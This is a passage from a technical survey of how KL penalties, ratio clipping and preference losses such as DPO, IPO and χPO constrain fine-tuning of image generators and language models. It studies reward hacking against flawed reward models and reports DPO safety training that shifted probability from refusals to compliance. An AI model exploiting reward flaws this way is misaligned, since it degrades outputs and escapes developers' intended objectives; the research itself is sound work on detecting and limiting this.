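On the PickScore task, training without the penalty made the images converge to a single style, and different random starts gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this. The quality measures showed no harm from leaving it out, and the aesthetic score was higher without it. Scores for individual images can't detect such a collapse, because each image may look good on its own.

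Liu and colleagues also argue that the penalty does more than early stopping would. The penalized runs took longer but reached about the same task scores with better image quality. This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, where a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. The difference may come from the reward. A GenEval score depends on the number, colour and position of objects, so a model can get a full score without giving up image quality.

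These results are good evidence that a tuned per-step penalty reduces reward hacking, even though the bound doesn't cover the 40-step images. They don't test whether the path KL is better than another measure of change. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

### Gated and data-anchored penalties

A uniform penalty also restrains useful changes. GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization), a 2025 method, applies the penalty only to samples whose reward seems uncertain. It also updates the reference periodically to keep it close to the policy, and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the others.

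The gate applies the penalty where the reward may be wrong, but the upper bound no longer holds, because samples that pass the gate can move any distance without penalty. If the uncertainty estimate misses a reward hack, the penalty doesn't restrain it. The penalty also limits only recent change, because the reference moves.

Other methods anchor the model to a set of images instead of to the reference policy's denoising steps. Fan and colleagues derived two such penalties for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of images made by the pretrained model. In that setting, they intended to constrain the forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), which equals the average of −log policy(x₀) over images x₀ from the reference, up to a constant. The ordinary denoising loss, which measures how well a model reconstructs an image from a noisy copy, bounds that average from above,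 again up to a constant.

One penalty adds a constant γ to the weight of every image in the denoising loss, so images with a low reward still influence training and the model is less likely to forget them. The other penalizes the squared difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' predictions on noised versions of the training images. Fan and colleagues found that the second penalty preserved visual quality better.

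The proof for the direct penalty applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't always satisfy it. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The step does hold on average if the pretrained model predicts the exact mean of its target, because the cross term then averages to zero.

DDRL (Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning), also from 2025, maximizes the reward while minimizing the ordinary denoising loss on a chosen dataset. This loss serves as the penalty. It doesn't depend on the noise in the policy's own trajectories, so it avoids the mismatch between noisy training and noise-free deployment that affects the path KL.

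Because it is a forward-KL penalty, it mainly discourages the model from losing kinds of images that the dataset contains, so it is well suited to preventing the collapse in variety that Liu and colleagues observed. It does much less to prevent rare new outputs, like those of the earlier 1 percent policy.

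## Clipping and preference losses in diffusion and flow models

Penalties on the path KL keep an image generator near its reference policy. Flow-GRPO and similar methods also limit each update by applying PPO's clip to the probability ratio of every denoising step. Other methods train on pairs of images that people or programs have ranked, and their only constraint is built into the loss.

### The log-ratio of one denoising step

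At a denoising step with noise of standard deviation σ, the old policy draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ_old. The new policy uses the same σ and a different mean, μ. Let d = μ − μ_old, and write the sampled image as μ_old + σz, where z is standard normal noise. The log-ratio is then

log r = z · d / σ − |d|² / (2σ²).

The first term is random, with mean zero and standard deviation √(2K), where K is the step's KL(old ‖ new). The second term is −K. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou et al., 2026) concludes from this formula that clipping depends heavily on which noise the sampler drew.

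Suppose K is 0.02 nats. The random term then has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times K. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, about 31 percent of samples fall outside the range, roughly half on each side, although the divergence is the same for every sample.

### Why the upper limit rarely acted

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias in the ratios as well as noise. The log-ratio averages −K, so typical ratios lie below 1. Samples with a positive advantage then seldom reach the upper limit, so clipping rarely stops the policy from making them ever more likely. The spread of the ratios also differs between steps, because the same d is larger relative to σ at steps with little noise.

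In one count of Flow-GRPO's ratios at each of eight denoising steps, none exceeded the upper clipping limit. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the final step.

The bias in the formula seems too small to explain this pattern. The clipping range was 0.9999 to 1.0001. If true ratios had a spread of 0.0001, K would be 0.000000005 nats, and the upper and lower limits would take effect almost equally often. True ratios also average exactly 1 over samples from the old policy, but Wang and colleagues report a mean below 1.

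A likely explanation is that training code for image generators commonly averages the log-ratio over all the numbers that represent an image instead of summing it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents a 512 by 512 pixel image with 65,536 numbers. If K is 8 nats, the summed log-ratio has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, and averaging changes these to −0.00012 and 0.00006. About 64 percent of samples then have a ratio below 0.9999, and only one in 7,000 has a ratio above 1.0001.

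If this explanation is right, the clip is far looser than it looks, because K has to reach about 6.6 nats at a single step before half of the samples cross the lower limit.

GRPO-Guard adds K back to the log-ratio and multiplies the result by σ, which leaves z · d, a quantity centred on zero. With this correction, both clipping limits acted about equally often at all steps. Gradients had also differed about 20-fold between steps, and a second correction reweights the steps to reduce the difference to about 2.5-fold.

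The corrected quantity still depends on the noise. It also no longer divides d by σ, so the same limit allows a larger KL at steps with less noise.

The table compares GRPO-Guard with the usual clip. Quality is the average of three learned scores (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), scaled so that the original model scores 1. The FLUX.1 runs used DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image generators.

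| Model and training reward | Task score, usual clip | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, usual clip | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The rewards were the same in each pair of runs and the task scores were nearly equal, so the faulty clip probably caused part of the quality loss. In an ablation on the text task, centring the log-ratio alone slowed the decline considerably. However, the GRPO-Guard runs also used a lower learning rate, 0.0001 or 0.0002 instead of 0.0003, which may have helped.

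None of these runs included a KL penalty, so they don't show that a repaired clip can replace one. On GenEval with SD3.5, quality still fell by 11 percent. In Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments, a KL penalty prevented most of the quality loss on GenEval.

The remaining reward hacking comes from flaws in the reward model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot eliminate it. The quality measure also missed some failures in the PickScore runs. Under the usual clip, the quality score rose by 16 percent even though the model drew nearly identical faces from different random seeds and distorted people's proportions.

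### Replacing the ratio with the exact KL

Flow-DPPO tests the divergence K instead of the ratio. Calculating the ratio already requires both means, so K takes almost no extra computation. Like DPPO for text, Flow-DPPO blocks an update if K exceeds a limit δ and the update would move the ratio further from 1. Flow-DPPO calculates the divergence exactly, whereas DPPO has to approximate it.

The noise no longer affects the test of size, but it still affects the test of direction, which checks whether the sampled ratio is above or below 1. Ping and colleagues derive a more accurate direction test. To first order, an update increases the KL when the advantage and (log r − K) have the same sign. They have not tried this test in training. Some direction test is necessary, because training collapsed when they blocked every update beyond the limit.

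The description of the method is inconsistent about σ. The printed algorithm compares |d|² with δ, but an appendix argues for keeping the division by the variance. Without that division, the limit would be looser at less noisy steps, as it is in GRPO-Guard.

Ping and colleagues trained three models on GenEval2, a harder test of whether an image contains the objects and relations in the prompt. They then measured PickScore on unrelated prompts to see what the models had lost. The table gives results for two of them, SD3.5 and FLUX.2. CPS is a sampler that adds less excess noise than Flow-GRPO's sampler, and Flow-CPS combines it with ordinary clipping. The KL figures are in thousandths and are useful only for comparing methods on the same model.

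| Method | SD3.5: GenEval2 | PickScore | KL from original | FLUX.2: GenEval2 | PickScore | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4 | 19.99 | – | 25.4 | 20.05 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 2.34 | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.77 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 2.05 | 82.8 | 18.45 | 1.07 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 1.16 | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.17 |
| Flow-CPS | 74.8 | 19.94 | 2.41 | 82.7 | 21.15 | 0.24 |
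| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 20.50 | 1.60 | 92.6 | 20.79 | 0.68 |

With Flow-GRPO's sampler, Flow-DPPO stayed closest to the original model and had the best PickScore on both SD3.5 and FLUX.2, but GRPO-Guard had a higher task score on SD3.5. With CPS on FLUX.2, the exact limit gave a much better task score than ordinary clipping but moved the model almost three times as far from the original. On the third model, FLUX.1, Flow-DPPO had a higher task score than Flow-GRPO (90.7 against 87.8) but a slightly lower PickScore (21.60 against 21.85).

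Flow-DPPO's advantage was clearer with two passes over each batch. The methods that clip ratios levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. A limit on change from the old policy should matter most when training reuses data like this. Since the reward was the same, these results suggest that the surrogate gap in ratio clipping contributes to reward hacking. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because Ping and colleagues chose δ for their own method and used published clipping ranges for the others.

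An exact limit on each update doesn't limit total drift. Under every method, including Flow-DPPO, scores on unrelated prompts rose early in training and then declined. In another test on FLUX.2 with several rewards, adding a moderate KL penalty towards the original model reduced early reward hacking and raised the final GenEval2 score.

### From likelihoods to denoising errors

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without sampling new outputs or training a separate reward model. Its loss falls as this margin rises:

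β · [ log( policy(preferred) / reference(preferred) ) − log( policy(rejected) / reference(rejected) ) ].

DPO comes from the KL-penalized objective, so its constraint depends on having correct log-ratios between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's. A diffusion model can't compute these log-ratios for finished images. In 2023, Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which replaces them in four steps.

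1. It penalizes the path KL, which is still a valid upper bound. Each log-ratio now compares whole denoising trajectories, averaged over the trajectories by which the policy could have produced the given image.
2. Nobody can easily sample those trajectories, because that would mean running the policy backwards from a finished image. Diffusion-DPO instead adds random noise to the image, as in ordinary diffusion training.
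3. It moves the average over denoising steps outside the loss, so that each update needs only one random step. The loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this gives an upper bound on the loss from step 2.
4. For Gaussian steps, the average log-ratio becomes the reference's squared error in predicting the added noise minus the policy's squared error, times a weight. In practice, the method uses a constant weight.

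Step 2 does not preserve the bound. A model's denoising errors give a lower bound on the log-probability it assigns to an image, up to a constant. The gap between this bound and the true value measures how much the added noise differs from the model's own trajectories. A log-ratio is the difference between two models' log-probabilities, so an estimate based on their denoising errors is off by the difference between their gaps. Either gap can be larger, so the estimate can be higher or lower than the true log-ratio.

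The one-number models from the previous section, x₀ = 0.9 · x₁ + noise and x₀ = −0.9 · x₁ + noise, show how large the discrepancy can be. Their outputs have the same distribution, so every true log-ratio is zero. If we noise x₀ in the way that matches the reference, the log-ratio estimated from denoising errors is −8.5 · x₀². For a preferred output of 1 and a rejected output of 2, the estimates are −8.5 and −34.1. At β = 1, the margin in the loss is 25.6 in favour of the preferred output, while the true margin is zero.

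### Leaving the images the model knows

FlowDPO applies the same idea to flow models, using errors in the predicted velocity. Its margin can grow even if the model gets worse on both images. Suppose every error starts at 1. If the error on the preferred image rises to 1.5 and the error on the rejected image rises to 3, the margin before multiplying by β is 1.5, and the loss falls.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that subtracting the rejected image's error pushes a model away from the images it learned to make. They picture those images as a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and call leaving that surface manifold drift. They prove that a small gradient step moves an output off the surface if the resulting change in the output has any component perpendicular to the surface. The proof applies to any loss, so it doesn't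 show that FlowDPO must cause drift.

The intended constraint would prevent this kind of drift, because KL(policy ‖ reference) is infinite when the policy produces images that the reference never produces.

Han and colleagues tested this with a small flow model trained to generate points on a curved surface in three dimensions. They labelled the surface's two bumps as preferred and the dip between them as rejected. One alternative to FlowDPO continues ordinary training on preferred points. Their own method, ThermoDPO, is FlowDPO plus a term that keeps the error on preferred points low. The table gives percentages of 10,000 generated points.

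| Method | In the preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0 | 0 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4 | 88.2 |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with a penalty towards the reference flow | 51.7 | 87.4 |
| Training on preferred points only | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, plus training on preferred points | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| ThermoDPO, weighted version, β = 1 | 92.7 | 92.2 |

At β = 1, FlowDPO moved almost every point to the correct horizontal position but off the surface. Adding a penalty on the distance between the two models' velocities prevented the drift but also most of the improvement. Han and colleagues varied β but not the penalty's weight in this comparison, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

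The failure comes from the surrogate, since the labels came from a fixed rule and every training point lay on the surface. A result from χPO, a version of DPO based on chi-squared, supports this. χPO changed the divergence but used the same velocity errors, and it also left no points on the surface at β = 1.

Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 1,000 pairs of images ranked by how accurately they showed the requested text. FlowDPO alone raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.46. With a penalty for moving away from the reference flow, text accuracy reached 0.92 and GenEval was 0.62. The model trained with the penalty scored 8.58 on HPSv3, a learned preference score, compared with 8.68 for the original model and 6.83 for FlowDPO alone.

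The penalty was nearly enough by these measures, but Han and colleagues still saw a noticeable loss of image quality. ThermoDPO had lower text accuracy (0.87) but a higher HPSv3 score (9.46). Its images also generally looked better in a side-by-side comparison, though this covered only 30 prompts and one of the authors was the only judge.

The ranking was partly responsible for the problem in this experiment. It was based only on the text, so the pairs provided no training signal for preserving anything else, and only the constraint discouraged other changes.

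ThermoDPO's original loss bounds the squared distance from the surface for a preferred training image that the model has noised and then reconstructed in one step. It doesn't bound that distance for images the model generates from scratch.

### When the reward model is to blame

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that maximized UnifiedReward, a learned score for images. The score rose throughout training while the images grew unnaturally dark. Training on HPSv2, another reward model, produced over-saturated colours instead. The kind of damage depended on the reward model, which suggests that it came from the reward models' own biases.

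They also blame GRPO's division of each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four similar images score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give the same advantages. Small errors in the reward model can therefore influence training as much as real differences in quality. The objective's clip and KL penalty don't correct the direction of such an update.

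Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. The paper reports less reward hacking and a 5.84 percent gain on its own benchmark, UniGenBench.

However, win rates don't remove the amplification. If the comparisons are consistent, four images have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 however similar they are, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation again gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates may help because they rest on more reliable judgements, since choosing the better of two similar images is often easier than scoring each one.

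*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on Janus-Pro, a model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens: HPS, which predicts human preference; Grounding DINO, which detects the requested objects; a language model trained to judge whether the image matches the prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

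Training on HPS gave vivid, over-saturated images that matched their prompts less well. Training on the two prompt-matching rewards gave simpler scenes and lower aesthetic scores. All four settings produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models give lower scores to images with such errors. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound and one flawed image made from the same prompt. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the sound image higher, counting a tie as half.

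| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 0.51 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| Prompt-matching language model | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 |

ArtifactReward, the paper's own remedy, uses a general vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, with a prompt optimized on about 200 labelled images. Adding it to HPS in training raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

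The reward models are clearly at fault in this study, since most of them can barely distinguish flawed images from sound ones. Hong and colleagues varied the reward but not the divergence constraint, so their results don't show how much tightening it would have helped.

Their test also suggests a weakness in two evaluations of constraints. GRPO-Guard's quality measure combined HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and Liu and colleagues judged Flow-GRPO's KL penalty partly by DeQA and an aesthetic score. These measures can detect faded detail or a loss of appeal, but they may miss many of the structural errors that training introduces.

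## Direct preference optimization and its implicit constraint

Direct preference optimization (DPO) began as a method for language models, which can compute the probability of a response exactly. The language version therefore avoids the faulty log-ratios of Diffusion-DPO, but it still has a surrogate gap. Its derivation starts from a KL penalty, but its loss has no KL term. The loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the training data, so it doesn't depend on how the policy divides the remaining probability among all other responses.

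### From the penalized objective to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the loss in four steps.

1. They start from the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, π\*(y) = reference(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.
2. They solve this formula for the reward: R(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / reference(y) ) + β · log Z.
3. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A reward gap of 1, for example, gives a probability of 73 percent.
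4. They substitute the formula for the reward into this model. The term β · log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. They then replace π\* with the policy being trained and make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · margin ),

where the log-ratio margin is log( policy(preferred) / reference(preferred) ) minus the same log-ratio for the rejected response. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. But the reference adds only a constant to each pair, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out. A developer could compute these constants once and then delete the reference model. Two reference models with the same constants give the same loss, even if they disagree about every response outside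 the data.

The missing KL term does no harm if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data contain enough comparisons of every possible response, though no dataset comes close to that coverage. Under these conditions, the margins determine the ratios between all the policy's probabilities, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, only π\* minimizes the loss.

### The same loss at different divergences

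Suppose a preferred and a rejected response each start with a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the preferred one to 0.001 and the rejected one to 0.00001. Their log-ratios are −2.3 and −6.9, so the margin is 4.6. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489, although the preferred response has become ten times less likely.

The other 99.9 percent of the probability doesn't appear in the loss. The table shows how the KL divergence depends on where it goes.

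| Where the other 99.9 percent goes | Loss | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Other responses, in the reference's proportions | 0.489 | 0.017 |
| One response with a reference probability of 0.01 | 0.489 | 4.6 |
| One response with a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰ | 0.489 | 49.9 |
| A response the reference never gives | 0.489 | infinite |

The loss therefore gives no upper bound on the KL and only a weak lower bound, since probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 for these two responses require a KL of at least 0.017 nats.

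A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. The intended optimum π\* lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β · log Z, which is at least the reference's average reward. If both responses in a pair are below this threshold, π\* makes both less likely. But π\* moves the probability to better responses, whereas the DPO loss for this pair doesn't depend on which other responses gain it.

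### Coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proves that this freedom can make DPO fail even when it has learned the rewards almost perfectly on the reference's own responses. We can illustrate the construction by adding to the earlier toy problem a response C that the reference never produces. At β = 0.455, the intended optimum is then (0.9, 0.1, 0).

The policy (0.880, 0.098, 0.022) also has a 9 to 1 ratio of A to B, so it has exactly the same DPO loss on every pair the reference could generate. The rewards implied by its log-ratios are wrong by only 0.01. But it produces C about 2 percent of the time, so its KL is infinite and its penalized objective is minus infinity.

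Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that for some finite constant C, no policy it might return gives any response more than C times its reference probability. They also prove that this condition is enough to keep the shortfall from the optimal penalized objective at most proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied rewards on responses sampled from the reference policy.

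A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so C is finite, but it can be enormous. If the policy could concentrate on a response with reference probability e⁻⁵⁰, C would be about 5 × 10²¹, which would make the guarantee useless.

Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty requires the reference to cover only policies within a limited KL of it, rather than all policies. The best policy's KL is again at most its gain in reward divided by β, which is at most 2R/β if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 20 nats.

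This comparison assumes that training reaches the optimum of the penalized objective and that the reward model's scores are bounded. Developers can bound those scores by clipping them, but they can't ensure that DPO's implied rewards are bounded without checking every possible response. Song and colleagues also concede that a bounded KL still allows exponentially large probability ratios, so their guarantee for reinforcement learning can be weak too.

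### IPO's bounded target

DPO can also move the policy too far from the reference model on the responses in its data. Most datasets have one label per pair, and an infinite reward gap fits a single label best, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.01 at a margin of 46 nats. With a larger β, the loss reaches that value at a smaller margin, but the margin still has no limit.

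Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which does not need the Bradley–Terry model, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. IPO keeps the KL penalty but uses a different reward: the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from the reference. This reward can't exceed 1. By the same algebra as in DPO, the best log-ratio margin is the difference between the two responses' rewards, divided by β (*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sketches the derivation). The resulting loss, as given in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), is

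( margin − 1/(2β) )².

At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5, so even unanimous labels don't push the margin towards infinity. If 73 percent of people prefer one response, the average loss is smallest at a margin of 2.3, compared with 10 for DPO.

IPO limits the difference between two log-ratios but not either log-ratio itself. In the worked example, where the preferred response's probability fell to 0.001, the IPO loss drops from 25 to 0.16. Like DPO, IPO does not constrain where the other 99.9 percent of the probability goes. Song and colleagues prove that IPO can also end with an infinite KL when coverage is incomplete.

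The square does penalize ordinary changes. Expanding it gives margin² − margin/β, plus a constant. If both responses are sampled from the reference, the average of margin² is twice the variance of the log-ratio under the reference, which is close to four times the KL for small changes. For a policy with probabilities (0.55, 0.45) and a reference with (0.5, 0.5), the average is 0.0201 and four times the KL is 0.0200.

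The approximation fails for rare responses. The earlier policy, which 1 percent of the time gives a response with a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰, has a KL of 0.444 nats. But its average margin² is only about 10⁻¹⁸, because pairs sampled from the reference almost never contain that response.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss permits the preferred response to become less likely, but that doesn't explain why this happens during training. The DPO gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. If each response had its own parameter, training on one pair of equally likely responses would make the preferred one more likely. But in a language model all responses share parameters, so this isn't guaranteed.

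In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses during successful training. They trace it to the vectors the model uses to represent text. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of the context's vector and the token's vector. A training step on one preference pair moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

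In a toy version with one-dimensional vectors, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training prefers "No" to "Never", so it moves the context vector in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, towards "Yes". If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" start at 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, a step of length 2 changes them to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.002. The log-probability margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 2, as intended, but the most likely answer is now "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

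Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They first trained each model on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
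| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The last case is harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing "Yes". Experiments with IPO gave similar results, so a bounded target does not prevent displacement.

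The same effect undermined safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Each model generated two responses per request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

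For more than 70 percent of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training on two similar refusals reduced the probability of both and moved that probability to compliant responses. The labels didn't cause this shift, since compliance was never labeled as better than refusal, and breaking ties at random gave similar results.

A limit on the true KL would not necessarily have prevented this. If the refusal rates reflect sampled responses, the data processing inequality implies only that Llama's change required a KL of at least 0.37 nats, averaged over prompts. The full penalized objective would also have opposed the change because compliance would have earned a lower reward as well as adding to the KL. DPO's surrogate loses both of these effects for responses outside the data.

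Razin and colleagues also developed a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. It adds up the model's internal vectors along each response and measures how similar the two sums are. When they trained on subsets of 512 pairs, the preferred responses' log-probability consistently fell more for subsets with higher scores, and it rose for those with the lowest scores. Training only on the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but keeping more did not.

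Displacement is sometimes useful. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with comparisons covering only half of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the best unseen response more likely. The shared features let the model correctly infer that this unseen response was better. The same kind of generalization moved the toy model from "No" to "Yes", so whether displacement helps depends on what the model infers about responses outside the comparisons.

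### Adding a chi-squared term

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) derive χPO, a version of DPO with a stronger penalty than KL. Its objective is reward minus β · (KL + ½ · χ²). In the loss, χPO replaces each log-ratio log w with w + log w, where w is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It also clips the difference between the two responses' values of w + log w.

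This changes the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1 + R/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the first limit is 11 and the second is about 22,000.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why this matters when a reward estimate is wrong. The reference policy gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. A bad response has a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of 1 in 2,000. No comparisons in the data include the bad response, and its learned reward is 1. At β = 0.05, the KL-optimal policy chooses the bad response 96 percent of the time, while the policy with the added chi-squared term chooses it 0.5 percent of the time.

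They prove that with n comparisons, χPO's reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to

√( (1 + χ²) / n ),

where χ² is the comparison policy's own chi-squared divergence from the reference. The result is therefore nearly as good as any policy the reference covers well, even if it covers others badly. The guarantee assumes that the reference generated the data, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the developer chose a suitable β, which depends on unknown quantities.

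It also assumes that every policy that training could return has bounded implied rewards, and therefore limited probability ratios, on all responses. Huang and colleagues suggest enforcing this by clipping, but the clip in the loss applies only to pairs in the data. In the worked example, the χPO loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.693 to 0.485, again no matter where the other 99.9 percent goes. The χPO loss has a safer optimum, but the loss alone doesn't bound the policy's chi-squared divergence.

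Huang and colleagues compared the methods on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

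χPO was much less sensitive to a small β or a long run, and its KL from the reference was lower at the same β. But the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, because it adds a term. At each method's best setting, the difference of 0.7 points is within the margin of error.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that misleading labels can make all these methods fail when the data come from a different model. In their example, there are three possible responses, one of which is bad and rarely appears in the data. With a probability of at least 10 percent, a label favours the bad response by chance. DPO and IPO then lose more than 0.15 in mean reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, at any β, and χPO does so for β up to 1/3.

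One example of the problem uses a uniform reference and considers only policies with limited differences between responses. The KL divergence of any such policy from the reference is at most about 0.12 nats. The damage comes from errors in the labels, so a tighter surrogate for the divergence would do little to prevent it.

### Measured drift and overoptimization

DPO starts training from the reference policy, so a short run with a low learning rate might keep the trained policy close to the reference even without a bound. Song and colleagues measured how far the policy moved in a summarization task. After one pass over the data, KL(policy ‖ reference) was 44.9 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69.0 nats for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Summaries were limited to 53 tokens, so the larger model's KL was at least 1.3 nats per token.

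*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found consistent overoptimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC across a range of KL budgets and in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC stops increasing the preferred response's lead once it reaches a set margin, so limiting the margin doesn't prevent overoptimization.

These curves don't isolate the effect of the missing constraint. Gao and colleagues found similar curves in reinforcement learning, and an explicit KL penalty didn't measurably improve them. Errors in the learned preferences could therefore cause the curves to turn down even with a KL constraint enforced.

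### Which remedies restore a bound

The most direct remedy is to sample responses from the policy during training and use them to penalize its KL divergence from the reference. Song and colleagues do this by adding λ · KL(policy ‖ reference) to the DPO loss, using the correct sequence-level gradient. The samples need no labels.

The penalty restores a bound on the KL. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 and can't be negative, so if the penalized loss ends no higher than it started, the KL on the training prompts is at most 0.693/λ. The bound can still be loose. In the summarization task, the penalty reduced the KL from 44.9 to 27.1 nats for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 nats for the larger one. Win rates rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent for the smaller model and from 44.4 to 50.5 percent for the larger one.

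Developers can also use online sampling to collect new preference labels on the current policy's responses. If training has shifted probability to bad responses, those responses can then appear in the data and lose comparisons. This can correct drift, but it doesn't bound the KL, and Huang and colleagues note that the labels are costly. Generating the pairs from the initial model alone isn't enough, since Razin and colleagues did that in their refusal experiment and probability still shifted to bad responses.

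Adding α times the average of −log policy(preferred) to the loss, a likelihood term, gives a different bound. By the same argument, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can't fall by more than 0.693/α. In the worked example, the fall from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the total loss if α were above 0.09. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

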